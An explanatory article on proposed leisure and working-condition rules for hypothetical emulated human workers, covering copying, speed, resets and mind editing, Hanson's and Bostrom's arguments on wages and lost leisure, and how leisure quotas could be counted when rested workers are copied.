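# Mandatory Leisure and Working-Condition Rules for Emulated Workers

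## What is an emulated worker, and what would rules on its working conditions cover?

An emulated worker is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Nobody has built one, but scholars have written about the idea because such a worker would have a human mind and yet exist as data on a computer, a combination labour law has never had to cover. An employer could copy the worker, run it at a thousand times human speed, pause it for a year, restore it to an earlier state, or change what it wants. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects competition to drive the wages of such workers down to little more than the cost of running them, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that competition could eliminate their leisure altogether. Working-condition rules would aim to prevent that. They would require time off,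 limit how fast and how long a worker runs, and forbid employers to alter a worker's mind without consent.

### From a brain to a program

Hanson described how a person could be emulated in an article for the futurist magazine Extropy (1994). Scientists would first learn how the brain's small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) change state as they interact. They would then take one brain apart and record the state and connections of every unit. Finally, they would run the resulting model on a computer and give it a physical or virtual body. If the models of the units are good enough, the whole should respond to the world as the original person would. Nobody has to understand how thought works at any higher level. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without knowing why the program works.

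*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves "emulation" for a model that produces the same outputs as the brain through the same internal causes. A convincing imitation of a person may not meet that definition. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the language model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. Lifelike behaviour is also weaker evidence of emulation than it looks. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring map to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. Although worms have no legs, the result walked very much like a fly.

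By late 2026 no one had emulated a human being, and the technology had only partly reached the fruit fly. In September a consortium published a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, as Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced. The map covers 166,700 neurons and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, which leaves mice and eventually humans to the future. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 fly neurons steering a virtual body to food, but the company says the model largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger, among other things. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that pre-programmed routines in the body produced the walking.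 Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, adds that a wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. For the mouse, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) reported a simulation of the whole cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole. Existing simulations that approach human scale are tests of whether the hardware can cope, and they use simplified neurons and do not model any particular person.

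Hanson's article leaves open whether a finished emulation would feel anything. It notes only that the emulation would have to act as if it did, so many people would believe that it did. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) say that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. The case for protective rules needs something like that premise, but it does not need proof of consciousness.

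### What an employer could do to it

A stored state contains everything that makes the worker who it is. Whoever controls the hardware can perform operations on that state, five of which matter for working conditions.

- *Copying.* The employer reads out the worker's state and writes it into a second machine while the first keeps running. Two identical minds now exist, and they drift apart as their experiences differ. The copy arrives with all the skills of the original and can start at once.
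- *Changing speed.* The same mind runs faster on more hardware. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy of emulations, estimates that the cost of running one is proportional to its speed, probably up to a million times faster than a human and down to a million times slower.
- *Pausing.* The employer stops the computation and keeps the state. The worker experiences no gap. The world just jumps ahead, so a pause gives no rest.
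- *Resetting.* The employer restarts the worker from an earlier saved state and discards everything since. Hanson thinks that emulations could afford to save a state at least every five minutes of their own time. A reset removes fatigue. It also removes whatever the worker had learned, agreed to or decided to complain about.
- *Editing.* The employer changes the model itself, and with it memories, moods, desires or beliefs. Hanson expects only a limited set of useful tweaks, because the brain would remain poorly understood even after people could copy it.

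Poor understanding is less of a safeguard than it sounds, because resets make trial and error easy. In a 1994 article, Hanson raised the possibility that someone would try crude interventions, equivalent to drugs or even torture, from an identical starting point until one worked. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that natural human variety would make it unnecessary, but he thought that if it were effective, someone would probably do it.

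Bradley and Saad combine these operations in a story set in 2080, in which a company called OpenMind develops an emulation called Emma. She is a composite of thousands of brain scans, so she is not quite an emulated worker in the sense used above, but the company could treat a copy of one person the same way. It erases her memory after undesirable choices, adjusts her parameters and tests her again. It induces stress or fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts, until she stops having them. Because sleep is costly to run, the company rolls her back to an earlier, more productive state instead of letting her sleep.

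Speed calls for some arithmetic. Subjective time is time as the emulated mind lives through it, and clock time is time as measured in the physical world outside the computer. Running speed is the first divided by the second:

$$\text{running speed} = \frac{\text{subjective time}}{\text{clock time}}$$

In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview about the book, Hanson says emulated workers would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, a worker experiences 1,000 subjective days, or about two years and nine months, in one clock day. A rest of eight subjective hours takes 29 seconds of clock time.

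### Why free copying would push wages down

Hanson's 1994 argument starts with an emulated contract lawyer who gets an offer from someone willing to pay to copy her. The steps below follow his reasoning but use invented prices.

1. Suppose that hardware and energy for one lawyer cost \$10 per subjective day, and that contract law pays \$200. The lawyer would consider a life on \$15 worth living.
2. She agrees to the copy. If the copy has no money, a lender can pay for its hardware and collect repayment out of the large gap between \$200 and \$15.
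3. The copy needs no childhood and no law school, so it competes for work immediately. The same reasoning applies to the next copy and the one after that, and the wage falls as they arrive.
4. Copying stops paying when the wage nears \$15. Lawyers who hold out for more lose their jobs, even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and a large share of the profession now consists of copies of one woman.
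5. If another capable lawyer will accept \$12, lenders prefer to finance copies of that one. Repeated over many rounds, this selects for people who will work for less and less.

The process ends at a subsistence wage, which only just covers the hardware and energy that keep the worker running. Hanson grants that most people alive today would refuse to work on those terms, but argues that their refusal would not matter much because the few who accept would soon make up most of the workforce. According to the 2016 book, once people have scanned about 1,000 humans who compete for jobs and found about 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages should be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.

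Poverty of this kind need not involve hunger, pain or sickness, and Hanson expects leisure to take place in very comfortable virtual surroundings, but poor workers would have little time for it. If hardware cost is proportional to speed, a subjective hour costs the same at any speed, and an hour off costs as much as an hour at work. If each hour costs *c*, a worker who runs for 24 subjective hours and works *h* of them must earn at least 24*c*/*h* per working hour to break even. That comes to 3*c* for an eight-hour day and 2*c* for a twelve-hour day, against *c* for a worker who never stops. Unless rest raises output enough to cover its cost, the worker with the shorter day loses the contract. Some rest probably does, and Hanson guesses that the working day would be about twelve subjective hours.

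This forecast depends on several assumptions, most of which Hanson states openly. Copying has to be cheap, because if a copy cost as much as raising and training a child, the number of workers could not grow faster than the amount of work. Markets also have to be competitive. A family of copies that controlled the supply of its own skill could keep its price up, and the Extropy article mentions that some families might want to decide centrally how many copies to make for that reason. Finally, regulation has to be light. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the fall in wages, though he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. Working-condition rules would change this last assumption, so his forecast, which describes a world without them, is not evidence that they would fail.

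Hanson also assumed that emulations would arrive before other kinds of AI could do most human jobs, and that AI research would then be less than halfway to human-level ability. The order now looks reversed. Bradley and Saad note that deep learning has advanced quickly while progress towards detailed human emulations has been modest, and that such emulations may be decades away, if they come at all. Employers who can already buy cheaper software might have little use for emulated people. But the same software could speed up research on emulation, which is one reason Bradley and Saad give for thinking about the subject now.

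### What the rules would have to say

Required off-duty time is the rule closest to existing labour law. It means subjective time in which a worker is conscious, free of the employer's tasks and able to choose what to do. If the definition left out consciousness and choice, an employer could count time when the worker was paused, or a scripted afternoon on a virtual beach. The rule must also specify whether it counts subjective or clock hours, since for a worker running at 1,000 times human speed, eight subjective hours take 29 seconds of clock time, while eight clock hours are most of a subjective year.

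Limits on speed and continuous operation would govern how the mind runs, regardless of its task. A speed limit would cap the ratio of subjective to clock time. A limit on continuous operation would cap how much subjective time a worker may experience without a break, or perhaps in a whole career. Hanson guesses that minds grow inflexible with experience and that a useful career lasts about a subjective century, which takes five weeks of clock time at 1,000 times human speed. No one has data on this, but his earlier article speculated that emulations might "go crazy in some now unknown way" after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years.

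A ban on coercive editing would forbid employers from changing a worker's memories, moods, desires or beliefs without free and informed consent. It would be hard to judge whether consent is free, because an employer who can edit a worker's desires can also make the worker want to consent. The ban would also have to state whether it covers resets, which remove memories without adding anything.

Each of these rules would do little alone. An employer who must grant time off but may edit workers at will can remove a worker's desire for time off or give her a memory of time off she never had. OpenMind finds that Emma does best at many bureaucratic tasks when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation. An employer could get the same effect by copying a worker who really is rested.

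Most writers on the working conditions of emulated workers had other purposes than proposing rules. Hanson describes a scenario he considers likely and says he is not advocating it. Bostrom and Anders Sandberg wrote the 2008 roadmap from which Zanichelli and colleagues take their definition of emulation. Bradley and Saad credit Bostrom and Carl Shulman with the idea of rolling a worker back to a productive state, and cite Sandberg on the ethics of running minds that only half work. Their own paper comes closest to a list of prohibitions, naming ten wrongs that Emma suffers, including brainwashing, exploitation, confinement and destruction. A code could draw on this list, but it would also need quantities and someone to enforce them. The brainwashing charge corresponds closely to a ban on coercive editing, but no charge corresponds that closely to a rule on working hours. The exploitation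 charge concerns pay and consent, and none of the ten headings is about rest, although the company denies Emma sleep.

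## Why would competition remove leisure, and how widely would a rule have to apply?

An emulated worker uses as much hardware and energy when resting as when working, so competition favours those who rest least. Bostrom argues that no local rule could contain this pressure for long.

### What an hour off costs

If running a mind costs $c$ per subjective hour, and the mind spends a share $s$ of its hours on anything other than work, including sleep, each worked hour costs

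$$\frac{c}{1-s}$$

| Hours worked in 24 | Share off work, *s* | Cost per worked hour | Extra hourly output needed to match unbroken work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0 | *c* | none |
| 20 | 1/6 | 1.2*c* | 20% |
| 16 | 1/3 | 1.5*c* | 50% |
| 12 | 1/2 | 2*c* | 100% |
| 8 | 2/3 | 3*c* | 200% |

Rest gets more expensive the more of it a worker already has. Giving four hours off to a worker who had none adds 0.2*c* to the cost of each worked hour. Cutting a twelve-hour day to eight hours also frees four hours, but adds *c*. The cost of a rule therefore depends on how much rest employers would grant without it. If Hanson is right that workers would stop after about twelve subjective hours anyway, a twelve-hour limit costs nothing. A ten-hour limit raises the cost of a worked hour from 2*c* to 2.4*c*, or by 20%, and an eight-hour limit raises it by 50%, less whatever the extra rest adds to output.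 Hanson expects emulations to run faster in their leisure than at work, which would shorten the employer's wait but save little money, because a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed.

Workers who rest may compete mainly with short-lived copies rather than with workaholics. Hanson expects these copies, which he calls "spurs", to do most work. A spur starts at the beginning of a workday and ends or retires at the end of it, and he estimates that spurs save "a factor of two or three" in costs. The formula gives the same range. A copy that works for its whole existence costs *c* per worked hour, compared with 2*c* for a worker who works twelve hours a day and 3*c* for one who works eight. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, puts the possible gain higher, at severalfold on short tasks, if the employer always copies a worker at her peak.

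Savings that large are far more than it would take for competition to remove leisure. Shulman argues that where wages only just cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage lets one lineage (a saved state and all the copies made from it) outbid the others for the computers they run on. Workers who depend on their wages and insist on evenings off can then no longer afford to keep running.

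### Bostrom's case that leisure could disappear

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) asks whether evolution, left to itself, would preserve what people value. In one of his two scenarios, uploads (his word for emulated people) hand over their mental functions to specialised modules until nobody conscious remains. In the other, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but stop doing anything for its own sake. This second scenario matters more for labour rules. The argument has roughly five premises.

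1. People enjoy humour, games, art, friendship and sport because the dispositions behind them were adaptive in the past. Nothing guarantees that those dispositions will be adaptive in an economy of uploads. Perhaps non-stop drudgery will be, of the kind that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".
2. Today's high incomes depend on slow reproduction. Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. People now want fewer children than they could support, and a child takes about a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity. Uploads could double their numbers in days or less, so their population would outrun any economy and income would fall towards subsistence.
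3. Leisure cannot rely on its value as a display. Parties, poems and expensive clothes partly serve to advertise wealth or fitness. But uploads that reproduce by copying have no need to attract mates for it, and an auditor could verify their qualities more cheaply by direct inspection. Some displays are not worth saving in any case. Bostrom's example is the Kwakiutl potlatch, in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.
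4. At least some people alive today would upload, make many copies of themselves and forgo leisure if that helped them multiply. Removing such people from the population would be neither practical nor ethical. New ones could also appear through ordinary learning and growth, and only a completely static society could prevent that.
5. Their copies would come to dominate even if they started as a small minority. With invented numbers, suppose that they make up 1% of the workforce and double every month relative to everyone else. They are the majority after seven months.

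Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for beings that stay conscious and pursue valued activities for their own sake. He describes two ways they could lose to competitors. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and its wealth shrinks towards zero. He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more meaningful lives.

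Bostrom does not predict this future. He writes that there is no strong reason for or against treating it as the default, and he only wants to undermine confidence that evolution will turn out well. The first premise is the weakest for emulated workers as defined here. Hanson accepts much of the same economics and still has his workers stop after about twelve hours. He and Bostrom differ on how far minds could be changed. Hanson assumes a limited set of useful tweaks, so his workers keep a human need for rest, and competition cuts their time off only to the amount that is profitable. Bostrom allows that people might recombine parts of minds into quite new designs, some of which might need no rest. A limit on altering minds would therefore protect some leisure even without a rule on hours.

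### Taxes, subsidies and a fixed quota

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a free market would give people as much leisure as they were willing to pay for. First, property rights may fail. Powerful agents with no interest in leisure could rob the "eudaemonic" agents, who value it, or get governments to pass laws in their own favour. Even if everyone respected existing property, nobody owns the resources of space yet, and the most efficient colonisers would get there first. Second, tastes may drift. If leisure-loving agents or their copies occasionally become pure workers, and fewer pure workers change back, the leisured population declines. Third, the survival of eudaemonic agents into the distant future is a public good. Even if a million people want it, each may see that a single contribution makes hardly any difference and spend the money on something else.

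He proposes changing the financial incentives. For example, he calls a ban on outsourcing to mindless modules simple but crude, because outsourcing is the best way to do many tasks. He would rather tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Firms would then outsource only where the return is greatest, and the authorities could raise the tax until eudaemonic minds did well. He would reserve outright bans, if any, for the most dangerous kinds of agent.

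A fixed leisure quota is closer to the ban. If the law requires every worker to spend half her hours off the job, it treats a filing clerk and a surgeon in the middle of an operation alike. A tax could achieve the same average at lower cost. Unbroken work costs *c* per hour and a twelve-hour schedule costs 2*c*, so a tax of *c* on each hour of unbroken work removes the advantage. In general the tax has to be

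$$\frac{c}{1-s} - c = \frac{cs}{1-s}$$

Employers would then pay for continuous work only where it was worth at least that much to them, and the revenue could fund off-duty time elsewhere.

Free copying makes the subsidy half of this scheme hard to design. If the state pays for off-duty hours and anyone may make copies, it will soon be paying for copies that do nothing but rest. Bostrom himself warns that a guaranteed minimum income for freely reproducing uploads would very quickly go bankrupt. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book, argues more generally that if newcomers draw on a common pool, the population probably grows until resources constrain it. The outcome changes if new copies receive their resources from their parents. The state would therefore have to tie the subsidy to hours worked, or require anyone who makes a copy to endow it.

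A tax also protects the total amount of leisure, but not the leisure of any particular worker. That suits Bostrom, who wants to maximise the resources that eudaemonic agents hold and is content for useful agents of other kinds to continue alongside them. It does less for an emulated surgeon whose hospital pays the tax and keeps her working. Labour law usually sets a minimum for each person, and the two approaches could be combined. The first few hours off in the table are cheap, so a code could give every worker a low fixed minimum (four hours in 24 cost 0.2*c*) and leave the expensive hours to taxes and subsidies.

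### Long hours as a contest

Two of Bostrom's reasons, drifting tastes and the public good, concern who will exist in the distant future, so they do not explain why a worker who wants an evening off today could not accept less money for it. Economists who study long hours argue that she could not because each worker's hours depend on what her rivals do.

In the classic account, *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976), employers cannot see how productive a worker is, so workers put in long hours to show it. Each has to work longer than she would like, because stopping early would make her look less productive. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) applied the idea to large law firms. Partners share their income, so they want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who are inclined to work very hard. They cannot observe that inclination directly, so they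 use billable hours as an indicator, which leads associates to work inefficiently long hours.

To test this, Landers and colleagues surveyed lawyers at two large firms in big cities of the American Northeast. *Agglomeration and Hours Worked* (Rosenthal and Strange, 2006) summarizes their finding that the lawyers wanted shorter hours even if that meant a lower income. According to *Observations* (Bleakley, 1997), about a third of the partners regarded hours as a very important sign of quality. The associates thought hours mattered more for promotion than anything else.

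Rosenthal and Strange looked for the same effect in the 1990 US census by comparing actual hours across occupations and cities. Young lawyers averaged 50.32 hours a week in New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, against 48.26 in Hartford, Milwaukee and Sacramento, while middle-aged lawyers' hours hardly differed. Big cities might attract hard workers or make work more rewarding, so the study separated out the effect of nearby rivals of similar age. Where getting ahead brought no financial reward, rivals slightly reduced professionals' hours. As the rewards grew, rivals increased professionals' hours, and much more for the young. In the three largest cities, this effect added at least one standard work week a year for young professionals. Workers without degrees, by contrast, worked less where more people shared their occupation.

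Surveys also suggest that the contest is specific to some jobs. In 2024 more than half of over 500 young associates told a legal recruiter that they would take a pay cut for fewer billable hours (WorkLife, *Gen Z lawyers grapple with work-life balance reality*, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* describes most partners as content with their hours. Among American workers as a whole, Shank (1986) found that only 8% wanted fewer hours for proportionately less money, while about a quarter wanted more hours and more money. Jobs with short hours can also be scarce for other reasons. A model by Rebitzer and Taylor implies that the market may supply too few of them, most likely where wages are high.

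A more favorable explanation for the long hours in the early years at law firms is that they help firms learn which associates would make good partners (Barlevy and Neal, 2017, *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*). Nobody, including the associate, knows this at the start, and a firm finds out faster if it gives associates more work. As evidence, Barlevy and Neal point out that lawyers who leave private practice or the partnership track after roughly ten years cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rises. If this explanation is right, limiting hours would slow the search for talent.

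Akerlof's mechanism fits most emulated workers badly because it depends on hidden ability. An employer can test copies of a candidate exhaustively before hiring, and Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand clans (a clan is all the copies of one original human) whose members everyone knows well. The mechanism fits training better. Shulman imagines an employer who tries different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, keeps the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deletes the rest. Both the prize for winning and the penalty for losing are far larger than in a contest for partnership. Even this resembles Barlevy and Neal's audition more than Akerlof's rat race, since the tests reveal ability that nobody knew about before.

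Ordinary emulated workers compete on price. Suppose two equally skilled lineages both work twelve hours in 24, and running a worker costs *c* per hour, including time off. Each can offer an hour of work for 2*c*, and they share the available contracts. If one moves to twenty hours with no loss of quality, it can charge 1.2*c* and win all the contracts. The other has to follow, and they end up sharing the contracts again with eight fewer hours off. Both would have preferred to keep the twelve-hour day, but neither can do so unless the other does too. This happens even when employers know everything about the workers.

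Kovvali and Masur (2025), in *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, describe a related trap in housing. Some workers put in extra hours to bid for a limited number of desirable apartments, the rest have to match them, and the extra earnings all go to the landlords. Emulated workers need computer hardware as people need housing, and Shulman expects them to bid up its price until it absorbs their wages. A rule that shortened everyone's hours would at first fall partly on the owners of hardware, since tenants who earn less cannot bid as much. Builders would then make less new hardware until the rent covered its cost again, and the price of labour would rise to cover the rest of the rule's cost. When all wages go on running costs, the number of subjective hours lived equals the total wage bill divided by *c*, the running cost per subjective hour. The number of workers would therefore stay the same, with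 each doing less work, if buyers of labour spent as much as before, and would fall if they spent less.

### From one employer to the whole world

Kovvali and Masur apply the same reasoning to firms. If a service company limits its workers' hours, competitors can attract its clients by promising round-the-clock attention, so the limit lasts only if the whole market adopts it. They argue for this effect but do not measure it. National limits raise the same question about competition between countries, where the evidence from human workers is mixed.

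Japan, once famous for overwork, now averages 1,607 hours per worker a year, against 1,804 in the United States, according to OECD figures cited by Kovvali and Masur. Two rich economies can evidently trade with each other and differ by almost 200 hours without the shorter hours disappearing. Governments have still worried about limiting working hours alone. The International Labour Organization's first convention, in 1919, limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week. France ratified it in 1927 on condition that Germany and Britain did so too, and neither ever did. Yet France had already passed its own eight-hour law in 1919. Its government was apparently willing to shorten the working day alone but did not want to be bound to do so while its main competitors remained free to allow longer hours.

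Human economies leave time for this kind of hesitation, because even a fast-growing one needs years to overtake its neighbours. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks. Suppose two such economies start at the same size, and one doubles every four weeks while the other, with stricter working-time rules, doubles every five. After 52 weeks the first has grown by a factor of $2^{52/4} = 8{,}192$ and the second by $2^{52/5} \approx 1{,}351$, so the first is about six times as large. After two years it is about 37 times as large. Two human economies growing at 3% and 2.4% a year would take about three centuries to reach a sixfold gap.

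Lengthening the economy's doubling time from four weeks to five means lowering its growth rate by one fifth. If growth is proportional to hours worked, cutting the workday from twelve hours to a little over nine and a half would be enough. That is close to a worst case, since machines also contribute to output. In a standard growth model where labour accounts for half of output, the same cut lengthens the doubling time to only about four and a half weeks, and an economy without the cut would be about 2.6 times as large after a year. Hanson extrapolates from earlier economic eras that the emulation era would last a year or two, so a rule might not have to last much longer than that in clock time. Workers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years.

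Shulman argues that a government could regulate working conditions within its borders, but a less scrupulous state might quickly gain economic and military superiority. Other states would then drop their rules to keep up, or the leader would spread its own values, by force if necessary. His concern extends beyond lost rest to superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members let themselves be deleted for the good of the group. Such a group could work from peak-state copies all the time and take risks that no ordinary society would accept. In his example, a first strike destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90% of the attackers. This would be a catastrophe for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism could replace the dead with copies. A state that banned deletion and coercive editing would be at a greater disadvantage against such a rival than one that only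 shortened the working day.

Bostrom reaches the same conclusion with an evolutionary argument. A local power that favours leisure lowers its own productivity, so selection then acts among powers instead of among workers. Powers that expect to lose may cut back on leisure even before anyone overtakes them. He argues that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent this, because it has no competitors. Shulman allows the same exception.

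The claim is less extreme than it sounds because Bostrom defines a singleton broadly. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that includes provisions for its own enforcement. A treaty on working time would largely meet the requirements of his argument if it covered every serious competitor and none of them could leave. The number of parties might be manageable, since Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few large city-states and negotiate over labour through their clans, with a thousand clans earning most wages. But clans outside the agreement would have a strong incentive to undercut it, so someone would still have to enforce it on them. Bostrom concedes that a power able to do so could also become a permanent worldwide tyranny, and he leaves open whether anyone should work towards a singleton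 now.

### Could a narrower rule survive?

Some rest would survive competition without a rule because it raises output. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed that a few hours of work a day can be agreeable, but that more effort becomes irksome and finally intolerable as exhaustion approaches. Naked Capitalism's *Immiseration Revisited* (2017) discusses a later diagram by Sydney Chapman, which has separate curves for short-term and long-term productivity. An employer who looks only at this week's output may choose longer hours than the ones that maximise output over several years, and a country that corrects this mistake grows faster than its neighbours. For emulated workers, however, an employer who starts every day from the same rested copy never has to deal with long-term fatigue. The case for rest as a way to raise output is therefore strongest for workers who must carry experience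 from one day to the next, since Hanson admits that spurs (short-lived copies made for a single task) forgo the chance to learn from their tasks. Even for those workers, it doesn't protect leisure beyond the point where output peaks, because any further leisure reduces output.

Mandatory leisure might survive in a country that falls behind, if others respect that country's property. Bostrom grants in a footnote that strict enforcement of property rights might confine the damage to resources that eudaemonic agents did not originally own. He still calls the outcome a disaster, but he is comparing ways the resources of the universe might be used. A working-time rule succeeds if the people it covers get their rest, even if they become a tiny fraction of all workers. Some of them could also share in the faster growth abroad by investing in it. If an investment grows as fast as an economy that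 doubles every four weeks, it returns about 19% a week, and a fund worth less than three weeks of a worker's running costs would pay for half of her time indefinitely.

All of this depends on the fast countries leaving the slow ones alone. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that property rights, contracts and trade already deliver most of the gains Shulman attributes to superorganisms, and at lower cost. He adds that shared values have historically held small groups together much better than large ones. If so, a superorganism the size of a country is less likely, and so is the war Shulman imagines. But property rights protect leisured workers who own something, not those who live on their wages. Hanson compares wage earners to farmers, who have long faced starvation if their land did not yield enough and have often lost out to more efficient rivals. Bostrom questions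 whether property rights would hold against neighbours who had become immensely more powerful, although he thinks some eudaemonic agents might secure their future by joining the winning alliance early.

A group of countries could also make access to its markets conditional on the rule. Under a twelve-hour limit, it would charge imported labour *c* per worked hour, the whole cost advantage of unbroken work. Outsiders would then gain nothing by selling overworked labour to the group, but they could still use it among themselves and grow faster. The policy deters them only if losing trade with the group slows their growth by more than the long hours speed it up. In the example above, the loss would have to exceed a fifth of their growth rate. Whether it does depends on the group's share of the world economy, which shrinks while outsiders grow faster. If the group starts with 90% and doubles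 every five weeks while the outsiders double every four, they catch up after about 63 weeks. The charge would have to persuade them to adopt the rule well before then, and customs officers would have to know which services came from workers who had really rested.

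## What counts as time off when a rested worker can be copied?

An employer of emulated workers can meet a simple leisure quota by resting one worker and then copying her. Each copy starts work refreshed, remembers the time off and can truthfully say she had it. When a copy tires, the employer deletes her and starts another from the same rested state. Working-time rules therefore need to specify whose hours count, and whether an employer may delete a copy who has had no time off since she was copied.

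### One rest, a thousand workdays

The scheme works like this:

1. The employer gives one worker time off until she is at her best.
2. It saves her state.
3. It loads that state onto as many machines as it has jobs.
4. Each copy works until she finishes the job or begins to tire.
5. The employer deletes the copies and goes back to step 3.

The first step need not recur until the worker's knowledge goes out of date.

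In Shulman's version, the employer saves the worker's state regularly, finds the moment when she was most productive, and starts every short job from there. He expects a large gap between peak and average output, because people get tired, distracted and bored, and produce nothing while asleep. In an invented example, a worker who works 8 of every 24 hours and averages 70% of her peak output during them produces the equivalent of 5.6 peak hours per day. Copies that start at her peak and end before it fades produce 24 peak hours in the same total running time, more than four times as much. If a job needs preparation, the employer takes a new snapshot after the worker has learned the background and copies her from that point.

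In Hanson's version, the employer copies the worker at the start of an ordinary workday, without searching for a peak. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012), a conference talk, describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day. Each morning his employer makes a thousand copies, and each does a two-hour plumbing job. All but one then end, and the survivor has the rest of the day off. Together they do 2,000 hours of plumbing and have 22 hours of everything else, including sleep. The plumber remembers working one hour in twelve, but about 99% of the hours lived are spent plumbing. The scheme is profitable because the employer pays for only one copy's evening and night. In Hanson's book, many of the tasks given to short-lived copies take about a subjective hour.

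An eight-hour day gives a similar result. One worker has 16 hours off, and the employer then copies her 1,000 times. Each copy works eight hours, after which the employer deletes her. Every copy remembers two hours off for each hour worked, but off-duty time as a share of all hours lived is

$$\frac{16}{16 + 1{,}000 \times 8} \approx 0.2\%$$

If running a worker costs *c* per subjective hour, an hour of work costs 3*c* for a worker who has 16 hours off after every eight hours of work, but 1.002*c* for a single batch of copies of a rested worker. Running a second batch from the same saved state halves the added cost of rest from 0.2% to 0.1%.

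Labour law written for humans would not obviously forbid an employer from copying a rested worker for each shift and deleting the copy afterwards. The European Union's 2003 Working Time Directive defines adequate rest as enough to prevent workers from injuring anyone or damaging their health through fatigue. A copy who starts fresh and ends after eight hours may never get that tired. Several of the directive's limits also work only if the worker continues to exist. It guarantees 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, which a copy who lasts eight hours cannot take. It requires a break only on days longer than six hours, so an employer could avoid giving one by deleting each copy before the six hours are up. If the purpose of time off is to prevent exhaustion, copying a rested worker achieves it more cheaply than rest does. A rule against the practice needs another purpose, such as ensuring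 that whoever does the work also has some time of her own.

### Whose hours should the quota count?

Suppose the law requires one hour off for every two worked. Its effect depends on the unit over which hours are totaled. None of the sources discussed so far compares the possible units, but four seem worth considering.

| Unit | The 1,000-copy scheme | What the employer may still do | Does deletion defeat the quota? |
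|---|---|---|---|
| Remembered life | Passes: each copy remembers 16 hours off and 8 worked | Reuse one rested morning indefinitely | Yes |
| Running copy | Fails: no copy has had any time off since copying | Give each copy 4 hours off, then end her | Yes, unless the rest must come first |
| Lineage | Fails: 16 hours off against 8,000 worked | Give one copy 166 days off and the others nothing | No, if deleted copies' hours stay on the record |
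| Employer's total hours | Fails in the same way | Pay unrelated workers to rest on everyone's behalf | No, on the same condition |

The advantage of *remembered life* is that it roughly matches how fresh a worker feels and how she would describe her own life. But it counts the same 16 hours a thousand times and leaves out the work of every deleted copy. It also hardly limits the length of a shift. A worker just back from 30 days' holiday remembers 720 hours off, so each of her copies could work 1,440 hours without a break. Counting only a shorter period of memory, such as the last 24 hours, would prevent such long shifts, but employers could still copy a rested worker.

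If time off is counted per *running copy*, each count starts at zero when the copy starts running. Each of the thousand copies then needs four hours off for her eight hours of work. The total is 16 + 1,000 × 12 = 12,016 hours, or about 1.5*c* per worked hour, and a third of those hours are off duty. The employer still prefers copying to keeping one worker with 16 hours off a day, which costs 3*c* per worked hour, but can no longer get work without paying for some leisure.

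Rest rules for emulated workers need to specify what a copy inherits. If every copy starts at zero, an employer can work someone for eight hours, copy her just before her rest falls due, and put the exhausted copy straight back to work. Rest already owed should therefore pass to the copy, but rest already taken should not. If one tired worker becomes ten, all ten need the four hours of rest. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a related problem in 2021, in a case about a Bucharest university whose staff held several contracts at once. It ruled that the daily rest period applies to all of a worker's contracts with the same employer together, so an employer cannot avoid it by splitting one person's work across contracts. Copying differs because it creates several workers, each as tired as the original.

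A *lineage* quota adds up the hours of a saved state and all its copies. This would fit Hanson's suggestion in the 2012 talk that the law hold all copies of a person jointly responsible for what any of them does. The average cost is again 1.5*c*. But one copy can take all the time off, and if, as Hanson assumes, minds that have diverged cannot be merged, her 166 days off do not benefit the copies who work.

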